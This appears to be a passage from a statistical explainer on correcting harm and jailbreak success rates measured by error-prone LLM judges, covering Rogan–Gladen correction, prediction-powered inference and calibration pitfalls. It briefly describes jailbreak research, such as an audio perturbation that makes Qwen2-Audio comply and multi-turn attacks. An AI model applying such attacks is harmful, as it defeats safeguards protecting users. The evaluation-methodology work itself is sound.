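*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 40% of flags are correct and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one flagged output is harmful rises from 40% with one flag to 78% with three. Requiring two flags lowers the false-positive rate per goal from 40% to 9% in the running example, but it misses goals for which the attack produced only one harmful output. It also does little about clustered false alarms, and the rate would stay at 9.9% in the earlier example where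 they all fall on one request in ten.

Human checks remove false alarms even when they cluster. With 200 requests in each arm, checking only the first flagged output for each goal would take about ten hours (about 290 outputs at two minutes each), but it could miss a harmful output that comes after a harmless one. Reading every flagged output would take up to 19 hours and bring the measured absolute reduction to within about a percentage point of the true one.

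Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) propose counting an attack as successful only if the judge returns a harmful verdict several times in a row. They tested four attacks on five open models, with two versions of Llama Guard 3 as judges. In their headline result, success rates fell by up to 30 percentage points when a prompt had to succeed more than once. In their detailed results, the rates fell by 12 to 24 points when the requirement rose from one harmful verdict to ten. The ranking of the attacks did not change.

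The fall came entirely from randomness in the judge. When Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to 0, requiring ten verdicts instead of one made no difference. With ten required verdicts, the rate for one attack was 86% at a temperature of 0 and 32% at a temperature of 1. Repetition therefore filters out verdicts that vary by chance, but it doesn't catch a harmless output that the judge consistently mistakes for a harmful one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) also warns that repeated verdicts on the same output are not independent.

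Requiring the judge to flag an output ten times in a row can also exclude harmful outputs. If a judge flagged a harmful output 80% of the time and its verdicts were independent, it would flag that output in all ten checks only 11% of the time. Setting the judge's temperature to 0 is a cheaper way to get stable verdicts, although it doesn't make them more accurate.

Evaluators could instead generate a new output for each check, which would test whether the attack works reliably. If a prompt succeeds with probability p each time, it succeeds k times in a row with probability pᵏ. A prompt that works half the time would pass all ten checks about once in 1,000 tries, yet an attacker who can try again would need two attempts on average.

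## How is a rate corrected with known sensitivity and specificity?

If evaluators know how often a detector misses harm and how often it raises false alarms, they can work back from the measured harm rate to the true one. The measured rate is m = f + J·p, so solving for p gives

p = (m − f) / J

Rogan and Gladen published this formula for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), where they call the share of positive tests "a bad estimate" of how common a disease is. Subtracting f removes the flags that the detector would raise if every output were harmless, and dividing by J scales up the remainder. In the running example, the corrected rates are (0.20 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 20% without the mitigation and (0.08 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 4% with it, which match the true rates.

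The formula requires that the error rates and the measured rate refer to the same unit, and that the detector is clearly better than chance. It divides by J, so it is undefined when J is 0. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction is unstable when J is small, because any error in m or f is also divided by J.

### The uncertainty of a corrected rate

Evaluators rarely know sensitivity and specificity exactly. They estimate them from a calibration sample, and the uncertainty of those estimates carries over to the corrected rate. Its variance is approximately

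[m·(1 − m) / n + (1 − p)²·Var(Sp) + p²·Var(Se)] / J²

The first term comes from the limited number, n, of outputs in the evaluation, and the other two come from the calibration sample. Var(Sp) is Sp·(1 − Sp) divided by the number of harmless outputs that people checked, and Var(Se) is Se·(1 − Se) divided by the number of harmful ones.

Suppose people have checked 200 harmful and 200 harmless outputs, and the detector flagged 160 of the harmful ones and 10 of the harmless ones. The table gives the corrected rates with 95% intervals and each term's share of the variance.

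| | Without the mitigation | With the mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected harm rate | 20% ± 3.7 points | 4% ± 3.9 points |
| Variance from the sample of outputs | 8% | 3% |
| Variance from specificity | 76% | 96% |
| Variance from sensitivity | 16% | 1% |

Specificity matters so much with the mitigation because 96% of the outputs are harmless. An error of one percentage point in the false-positive rate changes the corrected rate by about 1.3 points, which is a third of the true rate. Running the detector on more outputs would barely help, since the interval would still be ±3.9 points even with unlimited outputs. Checking 2,000 harmless outputs instead of 200 would narrow it to ±1.4 points, while checking 2,000 harmful ones would leave it unchanged.

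If evaluators treated the estimated error rates as exact, they would keep only the first term and report 4% ± 0.7 points. Hársfalvi (2025), in *Handling misclassification in statistical analysis*, warns that this makes intervals unreasonably narrow when the calibration sample is small or moderate.

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate validation study had found a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%, which give a corrected rate of 2.4%. But the specificity was estimated from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. The standard error of the corrected rate is 3.7 points, so the 95% interval is about ±7 points and includes zero.

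### Why the absolute reduction is more certain than either rate

If the errors are equal and evaluators use the same calibration sample for both arms, the corrected absolute reduction is (m0 − m1) / J. The false-positive rate now matters only through J, and the variance is

[m0·(1 − m0) / n + m1·(1 − m1) / n + (p0 − p1)²·(Var(Se) + Var(Sp))] / J²

In the running example, this gives 16 ± 1.8 points, a narrower interval than for either harm rate alone. Combining the two rates' intervals as if they were independent would give ±5.4 points, which is too wide because an error in the false-positive rate moves both corrected rates in the same direction.

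The next table shows what happens when the assumed false-positive rate changes and everything else stays the same.

| Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected rates | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 23.1% and 7.7% | 15.4 points | 67% |
| 3% | 22.1% and 6.5% | 15.6 points | 71% |
| 5% | 20.0% and 4.0% | 16.0 points | 80% |
| 7% | 17.8% and 1.4% | 16.4 points | 92% |
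| 8% | 16.7% and 0.0% | 16.7 points | 100% |

The absolute reduction changes by just over one percentage point over the whole range. The relative reduction rises from 67% to 100% because it depends on the harm rate that remains with the mitigation, which falls from 7.7% to zero.

With the calibration sample above, the corrected relative reduction is 80% ± 17 percentage points. This symmetric interval is only a rough guide because the true uncertainty is lopsided, as the table shows. *Exact inference for the risk ratio with an imperfect diagnostic test* (Reiczigel, Singer and Lang, 2016) provides a test and an interval for the risk ratio that do not rely on a normal approximation.

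The narrow interval for the absolute reduction is valid only if the detector's error rates are the same in both arms. If they might differ, each arm needs its own calibration sample. Checking 200 harmful and 200 harmless outputs in each arm would give an interval of ±5.4 points and require twice as much labelling.

### Estimates below zero

The corrected rate is negative whenever the measured rate is below the estimated false-positive rate, which can happen by chance. If the detector had wrongly flagged 18 of the 200 harmless calibration outputs instead of 10, the estimated false-positive rate would be 9% and J would be 0.71. The corrected rates would then be 15.5% without the mitigation and −1.4% with it.

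Some researchers replace negative estimates with zero. *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity*, which concerns antibody tests, builds this into its formula. Truncation avoids an impossible number but has two side effects:

- It biases low rates upwards. If a mitigation removed all harm, about half of the untruncated estimates would be negative and their average would be about right. With the calibration sample above, the average truncated estimate would be about 0.8%.
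- It distorts comparisons. In the example with 18 false positives, the relative reduction becomes exactly 100%, which looks like a finding but comes from the truncation. The absolute reduction shrinks from 16.9 points to 15.5, so evaluators should subtract the two rates before they truncate anything.

A negative estimate can also be a sign that the assumed error rates are wrong. Apart from sampling error, the measured rate has to lie between the false-positive rate and the sensitivity. That range is 5% to 80% for the running example's error rates, which are also used in Bristol Vaccine Centre's software guide, *single test*. Edwards and colleagues point out that an estimate outside the range from 0 to 1 means the assumed error rates are incompatible with the measured rate, and Ausvet's online calculator, *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, treats such results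 the same way. If the estimate is only slightly negative compared with its margin of error, chance is enough to explain it. If it is far below zero, the calibration sample probably does not represent the outputs in that arm.

### A better interval and a better use of labels

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the Rogan–Gladen formula to language-model judges and includes code for it. Its confidence interval comes from Lang and Reiczigel (2014), who adjusted the usual calculation for small samples. Their adjustment adds one correct and one incorrect label to each half of the calibration sample, adds about two flagged and two unflagged outputs to the evaluation, and shifts the centre of the interval slightly.

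In the running example, the adjusted interval is 15.7% to 23.4% without the mitigation and 0% to 7.4% with it, where the lower limit has been truncated at zero. The adjustment matters more when the calibration sample contains no false positives or no false negatives. If the detector flagged none of 200 harmless outputs, the unadjusted formula would treat its specificity as exactly 1, with no uncertainty. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* found that the traditional intervals contained the true rate much too rarely, while the Lang–Reiczigel interval performed as intended.

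Lee and colleagues tested the method in simulations with 1,000 outputs, a calibration sample of 200, a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. They tried 21 true rates from 0 to 100% and repeated each simulation 10,000 times. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where false positives and false negatives nearly cancelled. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time at all 21 rates.

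The calibration sample does not need the same harm rate as the evaluation, because the formula takes only sensitivity and specificity from it. When Lee and colleagues varied the share of positive cases in the calibration sample from 25% to 75%, the corrected estimate remained unbiased. They assumed that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in the calibration sample as in the evaluation, and they acknowledge that differences in output length or style could break this assumption.

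**Dividing the labels.** Lee and colleagues also derive a rule for splitting a fixed number of human labels between the two kinds of output. In the notation used here, it is

harmless labels / harmful labels ≈ (1 / m − 1)·√(f / (1 − Se))

Evaluators first label perhaps ten outputs of each kind to get rough error rates, then calculate the split. For the mitigated arm in the running example, the ratio of harmless to harmful labels is 11.5 × 0.5 = 5.75, so 400 labels would cover 341 harmless and 59 harmful outputs.

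This split is meant for a single harm rate and is not necessarily right for a comparison.

| 400 calibration labels | Harm rate with the mitigation | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 harmless, 200 harmful | ± 3.9 points | ± 1.8 points | ± 17 points |
| 341 harmless, 59 harmful | ± 3.1 points | ± 2.6 points | ± 13 points |

The uneven split improves the estimates that depend most on specificity, but it makes the absolute reduction less certain, because that also depends on sensitivity. Evaluators therefore have to decide which effect to report before they divide the labels. They also cannot know which outputs are harmful until the outputs are labelled, so finding 59 harmful ones would take labelling about 300 random outputs from the arm without the mitigation, or almost 1,500 from the arm with it.

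Lee and colleagues then tested the correction on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They estimated how often each of six models won, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the human labels for calibration. The correction reduced the bias for all six models, and the intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of 100 random splits. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

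The correction did not always improve the ranking of the models. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the uncorrected rates never put all six models in the right order, while the corrected rates did so in 37% of splits. With GPT-4.1, the correction lowered that share from 86% to 46%, because the noise from the small calibration samples outweighed the reduction in bias. When 40% of the labels went to calibration, the correction raised the share from 61% to 75%.

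Applying the same correction to every model would have left their order unchanged, so these corrections must have used different error rates for different models.

### When human labels alone do better

People who label a random sample of outputs can also estimate the harm rate without a detector. If they labelled 400 random outputs from the mitigated arm, they would find about 16 harmful ones and report 4% ± 1.9 points. If they instead used those 400 labels to calibrate the detector and correct its rate of 8%, they would get 4% ± 3.1 points. The detector adds 9,600 outputs, but the uncertainty in its specificity adds more error than the extra outputs remove.

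Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected rate is more precise than an estimate from human labels alone, assuming an unlimited number of automated labels. With the error rates in the running example, the true harm rate has to be above about 12.5%. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the detector doesn't help at any harm rate unless both exceed about 0.85. When both are 0.95, human labels alone are still more precise if less than about 6% of outputs are harmful. When both are 0.99, that threshold falls to about 1%.

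Lee and colleagues used Chatbot Arena data to place seven judges on this scale. None met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, where it agreed with people more often.

The detector is much more useful for an absolute reduction with equal errors. Here are two ways to use 1,000 human labels in the running example.

| Use of the labels | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
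|---|---|---|
| Estimate both rates directly from 500 random outputs per arm | 16 ± 3.9 points | 80% ± 9 points |
| Calibrate the detector on 1,000 random outputs without the mitigation | 16 ± 1.8 points | 80% ± 9 points |

The detector halves the uncertainty in the absolute reduction but does not reduce the uncertainty in the relative reduction. The direct estimate also does not require equal errors, so it is safer for a relative reduction.

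### Testing whether harm is below a limit

A developer may only need to know whether the harm rate is below some limit, for example before a release. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the correction into a test for this. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists the test's estimator as the Rogan–Gladen estimator under another name.

The test starts from the assumption that the true harm rate is at or above the limit, L. Feng and colleagues translate the limit into the rate that the detector would measure at that point, f + J·L, and then lower it to allow for uncertainty. At a 5% significance level, the model passes if its measured rate is below

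f + J·L − 1.645·√(V + L²·Var(Se) + (1 − L)²·Var(Sp))

V is the sampling variance of the measured rate at the limit. The table applies the test to the mitigated arm, which has a measured rate of 8%, using the calibration sample of 200 harmful and 200 harmless outputs.

| Limit on true harm | Measured rate at the limit | Pass mark if error rates were known exactly | Pass mark with the calibration sample | Result |
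|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.5% | 12.0% | 10.1% | Pass |
| 5% | 8.75% | 8.3% | 6.3% | Fail |

The true harm rate is 4%, so the mitigated model should pass in both cases. It fails the second only because the detector's error rates are uncertain. If they were known exactly, the pass mark would have been 8.3%. Feng and colleagues call this loss of power the "Oracle Gap". The lowest limit the model could pass with this calibration sample is about 7.2%.

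According to the paper's abstract, the method controls the rate of false passes in finite samples. The theorem is weaker, because it limits that rate to the chosen level, such as 5%, plus an error that shrinks as the samples grow. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations may fail with very small calibration sets or rare failures. If a calibration sample contained five harmful outputs, a detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 would catch all five about a third of the time. The formula would then use a sensitivity of 1 and set the pass mark too high.

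Feng and colleagues also derive when the test has more power than human labels alone. For large samples, the condition is

J² > [L²·Se·(1 − Se) / p + (1 − L)²·f·(1 − f) / (1 − p)] / [p·(1 − p)]

In the running example, J² is 0.56. For the mitigated arm and a limit of 5%, the right-hand side is 1.42, so people should label outputs directly and ignore the detector, which would be worth using only if its false-positive rate were below about 1.5%. For the arm without the mitigation and a limit of 25%, the right-hand side is 0.52, so the detector helps slightly. As with the estimates above, a detector is least useful on models that rarely cause harm, which is where safety teams would most like to use one.

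The experiments are consistent with this condition. Feng and colleagues tested small classifiers on toxic comments and hate speech, and an Alpaca model on safety questions, with Llama models as judges. All the methods kept false passes at about 5%. The corrected test clearly beat human labels alone when the judge was good, and also when the tested classifier was weak and so failed more often. Prediction-powered inference, which adjusts the measured rate by the average gap between human and judge labels, usually had more power than the corrected test. No practical method matched a test with exactly known error rates.

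### Two corrections in research on attacks

Two papers from October 2026 estimated their judges' error rates and used them to correct an attack success rate. The first, *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), studied an attack that adds a small disturbance to a spoken request so that the audio model Qwen2-Audio complies. To find which sound frequencies the attack needs, the researchers removed parts of the disturbance and measured how often the attack still worked.

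GPT-4o-mini judged 76.7% of 520 full attacks successful. One of the researchers labelled 120 responses without knowing which condition they came from. By those labels, the judge had wrongly flagged 2 of 21 harmless responses and missed 13 of 99 harmful ones. Its false-positive rate was therefore 9.5% and its sensitivity was 86.9%, so J, the difference between them, was 0.77. The corrected success rate is (0.767 − 0.095) / 0.77, or about 87%.

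Chen and colleagues give a range of about 83% to 95%, close to the range from setting both error rates to their lowest plausible values and then both to their highest. Including cases where one error rate is low and the other is high widens the range to about 76% to 97%. The variance formula gives about 78% to 96%. Because most of the responses were harmful, most of this uncertainty comes from sensitivity, unlike in the running example.

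The success rates for attacks with frequencies removed are uncorrected. With the highest frequency band removed, the judge counted only about 5% of attacks as successful, which is less than its estimated false-positive rate of 9.5%, so the corrected rate would be negative. The judge could produce fewer false positives on those responses, or the result could be chance, since the false-positive rate was estimated from 21 responses and could plausibly be as low as 2.7%.

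The second paper, *ATTCK-R*, tests attacks over several turns of conversation. In the 279 usable conversations from the validation sample mentioned earlier, its judge wrongly flagged 15 of 157 harmless ones and missed 18 of 122 harmful ones. *ATTCK-R* rounds these error rates up to 12% and 15% and reports that the measured success rate of 70.6% corresponds to a true rate of about 70%. However, its formula gives (0.706 − 0.12) / 0.73, or about 80%.

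Neither figure is reliable, because the researchers measured the judge's error rates for any policy violation but counted an attack as successful only if it produced a severe one. To correct the rate of severe violations, they would need the judge's error rates for severe violations. Lee and colleagues describe a version of the formula for several categories that uses the full table of human labels against judge labels.

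The paper also tests a mitigation, a safety prompt that lowered the average success rate of an earlier attack, GALA, from 89.6% to 60.8%. Correcting the first figure with the paper's error rates gives 106%, which is impossible. This again suggests that the error rates do not fit here, but sampling error might also explain it, since the judge's sensitivity could plausibly be as high as 0.90 rather than 0.85. The paper states that judge error contributes less than 10% of the measured 28.8-point difference. If its error rates were right, and the same with and without the prompt, the true difference would be 28.8 / 0.73, or about 39 points.

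A judge's error rates can differ between attacks, which weakens the researchers' argument that comparisons are still valid because all the attacks used the same judge. The smallest gap they report is 3.4 points, between ATTCK-R and X-Teaming. If the true success rate is about 80%, a difference of roughly 4 points in the judge's sensitivity between the two attacks could produce that gap. The two attacks also may not have had the same judge throughout, because X-Teaming kept its own GPT-4o scorer, whose scores the researchers converted to their scale.

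### Correcting only one arm

Chen and colleagues used the uncorrected rates whenever they compared conditions, which avoids the serious mistake of correcting only one arm. Errors with the same sign partly cancel when both arms are uncorrected, but correcting one leaves the other's error in full.

The running example doesn't show this problem because its measured baseline rate happens to be right. The problem would appear if the true rates were 10% and 2%, with the same detector.

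| Arms corrected | Without the mitigation | With the mitigation | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 12.5% | 6.5% | 6 points | 48% |
| Only without the mitigation | 10% | 6.5% | 3.5 points | 35% |
| Only with the mitigation | 12.5% | 2% | 10.5 points | 84% |
| Both | 10% | 2% | 8 points | 80% |

Correcting only the baseline makes both estimates worse than no correction, and correcting only the mitigated arm exaggerates the effect. If the mitigation did nothing and both true rates were 10%, the uncorrected rates would correctly show no difference. Correcting only the mitigated arm would produce a false 20% reduction, and correcting only the baseline would produce a false 25% increase.

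In the audio study, subtracting the raw 5% from the corrected 87% would give a drop of about 81 points instead of the measured 71. Correcting both conditions with the same error rates would give a drop of 92 points, which is more than the full attack's corrected success rate of 87%.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) follows a better practice by reporting both raw and corrected rates. It compares how often three kinds of pairs of scientific paper reviewers, human or AI, make similar criticisms, and it corrects the rate for each kind. A GPT-5.4 judge with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8% decided which criticisms were similar. Pairs of AI reviewers had a raw rate of about 20%, which the correction changed by less than a percentage point. Pairs that included a human had raw rates of about 5% to 8%. The formula lowers a raw rate of 5% to about 2%, so a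 rate of 20% for AI pairs would go from four times that rate to about nine times it after correction.

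## How does a sample of checked outputs correct a comparison?

The Rogan–Gladen formula needs the detector's sensitivity and specificity, but evaluators can correct an arm's measured rate without either if people check a random sample of that arm's outputs. Evaluators use the sample to estimate how much the detector overstates or understates the rate on average, then adjust the measured rate by that amount. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method, usually called PPI, for any quantity that a machine-learning model can predict, with examples from proteomics to census analysis.

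### Subtracting the average error

Suppose people check 500 random outputs from the mitigated arm in the running example. On average, they would find the following.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 456 | 460 |
| Total | 20 | 480 | 500 |

The detector flags 40 of these outputs, but only 20 are harmful, so it counts 20 too many, an average error of 4 percentage points. It flags 8% of all 10,000 outputs, so the corrected rate is 8% − 4% = 4%. In the arm without the mitigation, a sample of 500 would contain about 20 false alarms and 20 missed harmful outputs. These errors cancel, so the average error is zero and the rate stays at 20%.

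Each arm's sample estimates that arm's own signed error, so the correction works even if the detector makes different errors in the two arms. In the earlier example, the mitigation changes only the style of the outputs. Sensitivity falls to 0.50 and the measured rate to 14%, although the true rate stays at 20%. A sample of 500 outputs from the mitigated arm would contain about 20 false alarms and 50 missed harmful outputs, an average error of (20 − 50)/500, or −6 percentage points. Subtracting this error gives a corrected rate of 20%, which correctly shows no effect.

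PPI makes no assumptions about how the detector works, but it requires people to check a random sample from the same arm. Otherwise, the sample's average error could differ from the arm's by more than chance.

### How much weight to give the detector

A mediocre detector can make PPI less precise than human labels alone. In the mitigated arm, 500 human labels without any detector give 4% ± 1.7 points, while PPI gives 4% ± 2.0. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by adding a weight, λ:

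corrected rate = h + λ·(m − mₛ)

Here h is the harm rate that people find in the sample, mₛ is the share of the sample that the detector flags, and m is the share of all outputs that it flags. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the detector.

The term in brackets is the difference between the share of flagged outputs in the sample and the share in the whole arm. If the sample of 500 contained 46 flags instead of 40, it would probably contain too many harmful outputs as well, so the estimate should come down a little. The bracket averages zero over many random samples, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the detector is biased, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes.

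The best λ approximately equals the share of flagged outputs that are harmful minus the share of unflagged outputs that are harmful. In the mitigated arm these shares are 40% and 0.9%, so λ is about 0.39. The six extra flags would raise mₛ from 8% to 9.2% and lower the estimate by 0.39 × 1.2, or about 0.5 percentage points. We can also write the best λ as p·(1 − p)·J / [m·(1 − m)], so it shrinks to zero as the detector's performance approaches chance.

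The table gives 95% margins of error, in percentage points, when people check 500 random outputs in each arm. It includes the Rogan–Gladen formula with each arm's own error rates, which is equivalent to setting λ to 1 / J.

| Method | Rate without the mitigation | Rate with it | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone (λ = 0) | ± 3.5 | ± 1.7 | ± 3.9 | ± 9 |
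| PPI (λ = 1) | ± 2.5 | ± 2.0 | ± 3.3 | ± 10 |
| Rogan–Gladen (λ = 1.33) | ± 3.1 | ± 2.6 | ± 4.1 | ± 13 |
| PPI++ (λ = 0.75 and 0.39) | ± 2.4 | ± 1.5 | ± 2.8 | ± 8 |

PPI++ has the smallest margin in every column, but the detector helps much more in the unmitigated arm, where harm is common. With PPI++, 500 labels in that arm give the same margin as about 1,070 labels without a detector, compared with only about 690 in the mitigated arm. In practice, evaluators estimate λ from the same labels, so the guarantees hold only for reasonably large samples.

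### How much precision the better estimators gain

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples unless the judge is perfect. They also prove that, with yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any standard estimator that uses the same data. If the judge instead gives scores from 1 to 5, a method that estimates the average human rating for each judge score can be more precise than PPI++.

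Their simulations used 2,000 outputs, of which people labelled 1%, 5% or 10%. The true rate ranged from 10% to 90%, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity ranged from 0.6 to 0.8. PPI++ intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than PPI intervals. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals. That judge has a J of only 0.2, so the Rogan–Gladen formula multiplies every error by five. The detector in the running example has a J of 0.75, and its Rogan–Gladen margins are less than twice as wide.

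Chen and colleagues then used votes from Chatbot Arena to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models. They had between 414 and 494 votes for each pair of models, used 10% of them for calibration, and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge the same answers. Over 1,000 random splits, the average 90% interval was 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI, and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. In some comparisons, the uncorrected intervals never contained the true win rate.

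None of these estimators used only the human votes, so an important comparison is missing. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 votes in each calibration sample would alone give a 90% interval no more than about 26 points wide, so the judges seem to have added little or nothing. Their J was between 0.14 and 0.46, and even at 0.46, PPI++ should narrow the interval by only about 10%. The results are a good reason to prefer PPI++ to Rogan–Gladen when people have labelled a random sample from each arm, but they don't show that a weak judge can replace many human labels.

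### When two models share one calibration

Rogan–Gladen's one practical advantage is that evaluators can calibrate the detector once and reuse its error rates for every later model or mitigation, whereas PPI++ needs new human labels for each arm. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler examines the risks of reusing error rates.

As shown earlier, a shared calibration divides the measured difference by J, which is correct on average if both arms have the same error rates. If the detector is imperfect but better than chance, dividing by J enlarges the difference and keeps its sign. So if unequal error rates have already exaggerated or reversed the difference, the correction makes the distortion worse. In the example where only the style changes, applying the unmitigated arm's error rates to the mitigated arm gives a corrected rate of (0.14 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 12%, which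 increases the false reduction from 30% to 40%.

Fiedler derives a formula for the error that one model's calibration causes in another model's corrected rate. In the notation used here, it is

error = [p1·(Se1 − Se0) + (1 − p1)·(f1 − f0)] / J0

If the detector in the running example wrongly flagged 7% of harmless outputs in the mitigated arm instead of 5%, the corrected rate would be about 2.6 points too high.

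PPI++ cannot avoid this problem by using labels from another model's outputs. Fiedler shows that with such labels, PPI++ gives the right answer only when λ equals 1 / J, where it becomes the Rogan–Gladen formula.

Fiedler simulated two models, A and B, whose true accuracy differed by 5 percentage points. For each model, the judge's sensitivity equalled its specificity. In one series, he varied the judge's J for model A and kept its J for model B 0.05 higher. Intervals from the shared calibration missed the true difference too often even at moderate values of J, and more often as J fell.

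In another series, J was 0.30 for model A and rose for model B. The error from using one calibration for both models grew with the gap in J. When J was 0.60 for model B, the difference corrected this way was further from the truth than the raw difference, and its interval contained the true difference less often. Correcting each model separately with Rogan–Gladen avoided much of the systematic error but gave wide intervals, while PPI++ remained fairly stable.

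**The reversed comparison.** Fiedler also compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. This test measures accuracy, not harm. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct option. The answer key gave the true accuracy. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration and the rest for the comparison.

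The table shows Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5's, in percentage points. The shared calibration used labels only for Qwen 2.5's answers. PPI++ used the same total number of labels, split between the two models. The separate Rogan–Gladen corrections used twice as many.

| Subject and judge | True difference | Raw | Shared calibration | Separate Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
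| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

In biology, Gemma 3 was more accurate than Qwen 2.5 but scored well behind it in the raw results, because the judges accepted only 75% of Gemma 3's correct answers and about 98% of Qwen 2.5's. Correcting both models with Qwen 2.5's calibration made the false gap roughly twice as large or more. With Mistral Large as the judge, the corrected gap had a 95% interval of −49 to −19 points, which is statistically significant in the wrong direction. Correcting each model separately with the Rogan–Gladen method gave intervals about 100 points wide.

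PPI++ got the direction right but greatly overstated the difference, and with Mistral Large its interval of 6 to 24 points excluded the true value. This is probably because Gemma 3 did unusually well on the questions in the calibration third. The judges' J values for Gemma 3 were only 0.09 and 0.18, so PPI++ relied mostly on those questions. Both judges used the same calibration questions, so their similar PPI++ estimates are not independent evidence.

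Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with a confidence interval for the difference in J. In biology this interval excluded zero for both judges, a clear warning against a shared calibration. In maths it included zero, but the shared calibration still produced a statistically significant gap between two almost equally accurate models. An interval that includes zero therefore does not make a shared calibration safe when the true difference in accuracy is small.

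Raw results can also be nearly right by luck. In law, the raw difference with Mistral Large was +2.5 points, close to the true difference of +2.6, because the judge had overestimated both models' accuracy by similar amounts. Dividing the raw difference by a very low J changed it to +12.6.

These results come from two small models and four subjects, so the size of the errors may not carry over to safety evaluations, but the same algebra applies. An evaluator who calibrates a detector on the model without a mitigation and uses that calibration to correct both arms is doing the same thing as someone who applies Qwen 2.5's calibration to Gemma 3.

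### Correcting individual labels

PPI++ corrects a rate, but evaluators may also want to know how an effect varies with the topic or language of a request. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) developed design-based supervised learning for such questions in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. They are social scientists who use language models to label large document collections, for example to find hate speech. In one of their simulations, 95% confidence intervals computed from labels that were 90% accurate contained the true value only 40% of the time.

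Their method gives every output a corrected label:

corrected label = prediction + (human label − prediction) / π

π is the chance that people check the output, and the second term applies only to outputs they do check. In the running example, π is 500 / 10,000, or 0.05, so each error that people find counts 20 times. If the prediction is simply the detector's label, the mitigated arm has these corrected labels.

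| Outputs | Number | Corrected label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, unchecked | 760 | 1 | 760 |
| Flagged, confirmed as harmful | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| Flagged, found harmless | 24 | −19 | −456 |
| Not flagged, found harmful | 4 | 20 | 80 |
| All others | 9,196 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 400, or 4% of 10,000, the same as with PPI. A label of −19 means nothing for a single output, but the labels are correct on average, so evaluators can use them in a regression with topic, language and mitigation as variables. Evaluators can also replace the detector's label with a prediction from a model trained on the checked outputs, as long as that model was not trained on the output it is predicting. Egami and colleagues require only that evaluators know π, the probability that an output is checked, for every output and that it is never zero.

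Multiple imputation fills in the missing human labels instead. Evaluators use the checked outputs to estimate how likely flagged and unflagged outputs are to be harmful. They then draw a random label for each unchecked output from these probabilities and calculate the effect. They repeat this many times and include the variation between repetitions in the effect's uncertainty.

*Accounting for Misclassified Outcomes in Binary Regression Models Using Multiple Imputation* (Edwards, Cole and colleagues, 2013) used multiple imputation to correct self-reported outcomes in a study of 308 people. The odds ratio was 0.90 with self-reported outcomes and 0.60 after imputation, close to the 0.57 found in the subgroup with validated outcomes. The interval after imputation, 0.24 to 1.51, was only slightly narrower than the subgroup's.

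The imputation has to use separate probabilities for each arm. In the running example, 80% of flagged outputs are harmful without the mitigation and 40% with it. If evaluators pooled the two arms, they would estimate harm rates of about 16% and 8%, a reduction of 8 points, which is further from the true reduction than the uncorrected estimate of 12 points.

### Checking more of the flagged outputs

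A random sample becomes inefficient when harm is rare. If one output in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing no harmful outputs. Evaluators can do better by sampling flagged and unflagged outputs separately. Medical researchers call this two-phase sampling because they first collect inexpensive data on everyone and then validate a chosen subset.

Suppose people check 200 of the 800 flagged outputs in the mitigated arm and 500 of the 9,200 unflagged ones.

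| | Outputs | Checked | Expected harmful among checked | Weight | Estimated harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
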